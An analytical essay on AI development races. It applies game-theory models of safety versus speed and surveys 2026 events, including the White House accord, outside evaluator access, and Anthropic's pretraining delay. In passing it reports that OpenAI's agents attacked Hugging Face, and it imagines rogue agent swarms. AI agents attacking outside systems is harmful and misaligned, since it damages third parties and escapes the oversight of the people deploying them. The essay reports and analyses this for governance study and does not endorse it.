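The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues study developers who imitate whoever does best. In their model from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety precautions save money and work faster, but risk losing everything in a disaster. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize for finishing first is so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters. In the table, the prize in a safe race is worth 1 per round. A safe developer who faces an unsafe one earns nothing.

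| Risk of disaster | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer earns against a safe one | Safety spreads if its share is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | never spreads |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | never spreads |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 18% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 60% and a stag hunt at 70%. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives the general limits for a developer who works *s* times as fast without precautions. Developers are collectively better off being safe if the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but selection favours safety from an even split of safe and unsafe developers only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). In the example, where *s* is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these limits, developers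 mostly come to ignore precautions, although they would all be better off if everyone took them.

Punishing every unsafe developer would reduce this problem, but it would also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that a regulator can avoid holding back innovation by punishing only developers who break a voluntary commitment. Voluntary pledges can therefore help if breaking them carries a penalty.

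In Han's model, a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) argues that the risks of such a race do fall more on individual developers and users than on everyone. That may be true of a faulty product, but a catastrophe that ruined every developer would leave the careful ones no better off than the careless, so developers could not learn to be careful by imitating those who did better.

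### Slowing down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur. The firms can avoid this by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

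Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety research. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace themselves to safety research. If the disaster rate is below 5% a year, the extra growth outweighs the risk for the firms, and they will not keep pacing. Between 5% and 15%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above 15%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while.

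So a shared danger can sustain restraint between selfish firms without a government, but the restraint ends if the danger becomes small enough. The firms in this model count only their own profits, so they may keep racing at a risk the public would find intolerable. They also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, while in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments uncertainty about a threshold was enough to ruin cooperation.

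Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing at a disaster rate of 6% survives only when a breach is discovered within about a year. At 10%, pacing survives even if a breach stays hidden for nearly six years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. The teams have no agreement to enforce, so the leader can use information about the others only to judge how close the next team is. When firms have an agreement and can respond to a breach, they need to be able to detect one.

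In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival will go ahead anyway, a firm that waits faces much the same catastrophe and also comes second. A bigger danger encourages restraint only if a firm can reduce the danger by holding back, which depends on how its rivals respond.

### A rival abroad

China is an external threat that might unite American developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but in their model a foreign rival could undo the benefit. Suppose five developers with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capabilities and merge into two national projects. The chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42% if enmity stays the same, but returns to 67% if national rivalry raises enmity to 1.

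Those who think a state must race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks) usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, so the state cannot treat the opponent's choice as fixed.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants American companies to slow down and wants to restrain China. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he supports three bills meant to restrain China and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Restraining China may reassure American companies that they can be careful without falling behind, but it also gives China a reason to doubt that an agreement with the United States would be fair.

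### The promises of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the race model, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The change was public, but Anthropic had made the promise alone and could rewrite it without penalty.

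In July, employees of AI companies called for slower AI development in an open letter. Fudenberg and Koh write that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking Washington to back joint work with other countries on ways to control the speed of AI development. The signatories did not commit their employers to anything.

Amodei himself called for pacing on 12 September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same.

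OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from one of the organisations, Apollo Research, have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

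Outsiders could see this shortfall by comparing the terms of access with the promise. So far, OpenAI has faced little more than criticism for it. Anthropic could hardly retaliate in kind, because shutting out its own evaluators would make its systems less safe.

### The accord and the dialogue

On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signing followed growing concern about safety and calls for regulation.

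The accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency, and does not settle what the auditors should test. It is much easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether the audit is any good. OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. A weak agreement that everyone signs may therefore make it easier for companies to back out of stronger promises.

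The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. These deadlines make the companies' commitments firmer, but there is still no set penalty for missing one.

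A breach could also have legal consequences. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that lied about its safety controls might therefore be liable under existing law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation and prefers what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

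Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry does not have to slow down, although he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A shared fear of accidents may be enough to support this agreement, because each side gains from hearing about a dangerous incident early. Talks do not limit how fast either side develops AI. Either side would gain far more from breaking such a limit than from breaking an agreement to talk, and each would need some way to inspect the other's computing centres and secret projects.

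### A delay that nobody can check

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The essay's main news, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

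*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

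*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in a legal filing, where false statements are risky. But it doubts that the delay cost much. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading, and the share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though other events that day could explain the rise.

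Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, so this promise is even harder to check.

If the delay was as costly as Amodei says, Anthropic restrained itself without a fresh incident or an agreement with its rivals. Reputation may have given it a reason. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. This is a form of partner choice, as in the fourth view, and it doesn't require an enemy or a fine. It works only for practices that recruits can observe and care about.

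### Robots as a common outsider

AI might also encourage cooperation by making people see humanity as one group. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested a version of this idea in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* In one experiment, 323 Americans recruited online read either that robots were taking over many jobs or that this was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs objected to fewer of four kinds of neighbour, such as immigrants or people of another race (an average of 0.38, compared with 0.59 in the other group).

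In another experiment, 729 people divided bonuses averaging $100 per member among an imaginary community. When all the members were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29. In a third experiment, people rated outsiders about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale as in-laws, doctors and leaders if they also had to rate a humanoid robot. This doesn't necessarily mean that they felt closer to outsiders, since any human may seem preferable to a robot in those roles.

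The results were weaker when 583 people each wrote about one of three topics: robot workers, an anxious moment or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots sorted about one more of 12 human groups with themselves, but they were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the new sorting task distracted participants.

The newspaper article *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020) compares the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which people unite against an alien attack. But the experiments measured attitudes and small imaginary payments, and no participant had to give up anything for an agreement with a rival country. VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* objects that fighting racism is not that simple. IFOW's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* notes that prejudice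 is high in the countries that are automating fastest. The researchers attribute this to competition for the remaining jobs among people who lose work gradually and with no obvious cause. A swarm of rogue agents may be a clearer common danger than slow unemployment, but other countries can blame its owner.

### Whether alarm can sustain an agreement

Those who expect alarm to help can point to the autumn of 2026, when, within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of rival companies promised to admit outside evaluators and signed a common accord. Unlike an army that a coalition can defeat, AI may also bring new dangers with each more capable model. If the danger keeps growing, it may stay high enough to make pacing worthwhile. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

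The effect also seems to fade. Altman made his promise two months after the attack, and another two months later OpenAI's agreements fell well short of it. That is only one case, though, and other promises became more specific over the same period. The accord had no deadlines in September but several by December. Regular meetings and auditors could keep the accord going when people are less worried, much as a headquarters and joint command helped NATO outlast the Soviet Union.

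Alarm about AI can also speed up the race to build it. Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, and a government may conclude that it must have the most powerful systems first. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October with the stated purpose of ensuring that America continues to lead the world in the field, though it must also report on the risks. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, arguing that it competes to build superintelligence while setting an example of caution, and so encourages other companies to do both.

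Amodei would rely on law rather than on alarm or good examples. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new leading model to build the next one. Regulators could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Such a law would give American companies a reason to take these precautions even in a year without incidents. It would not bind Chinese developers, though, and a later Congress could repeal it for fear that American companies would fall behind them.
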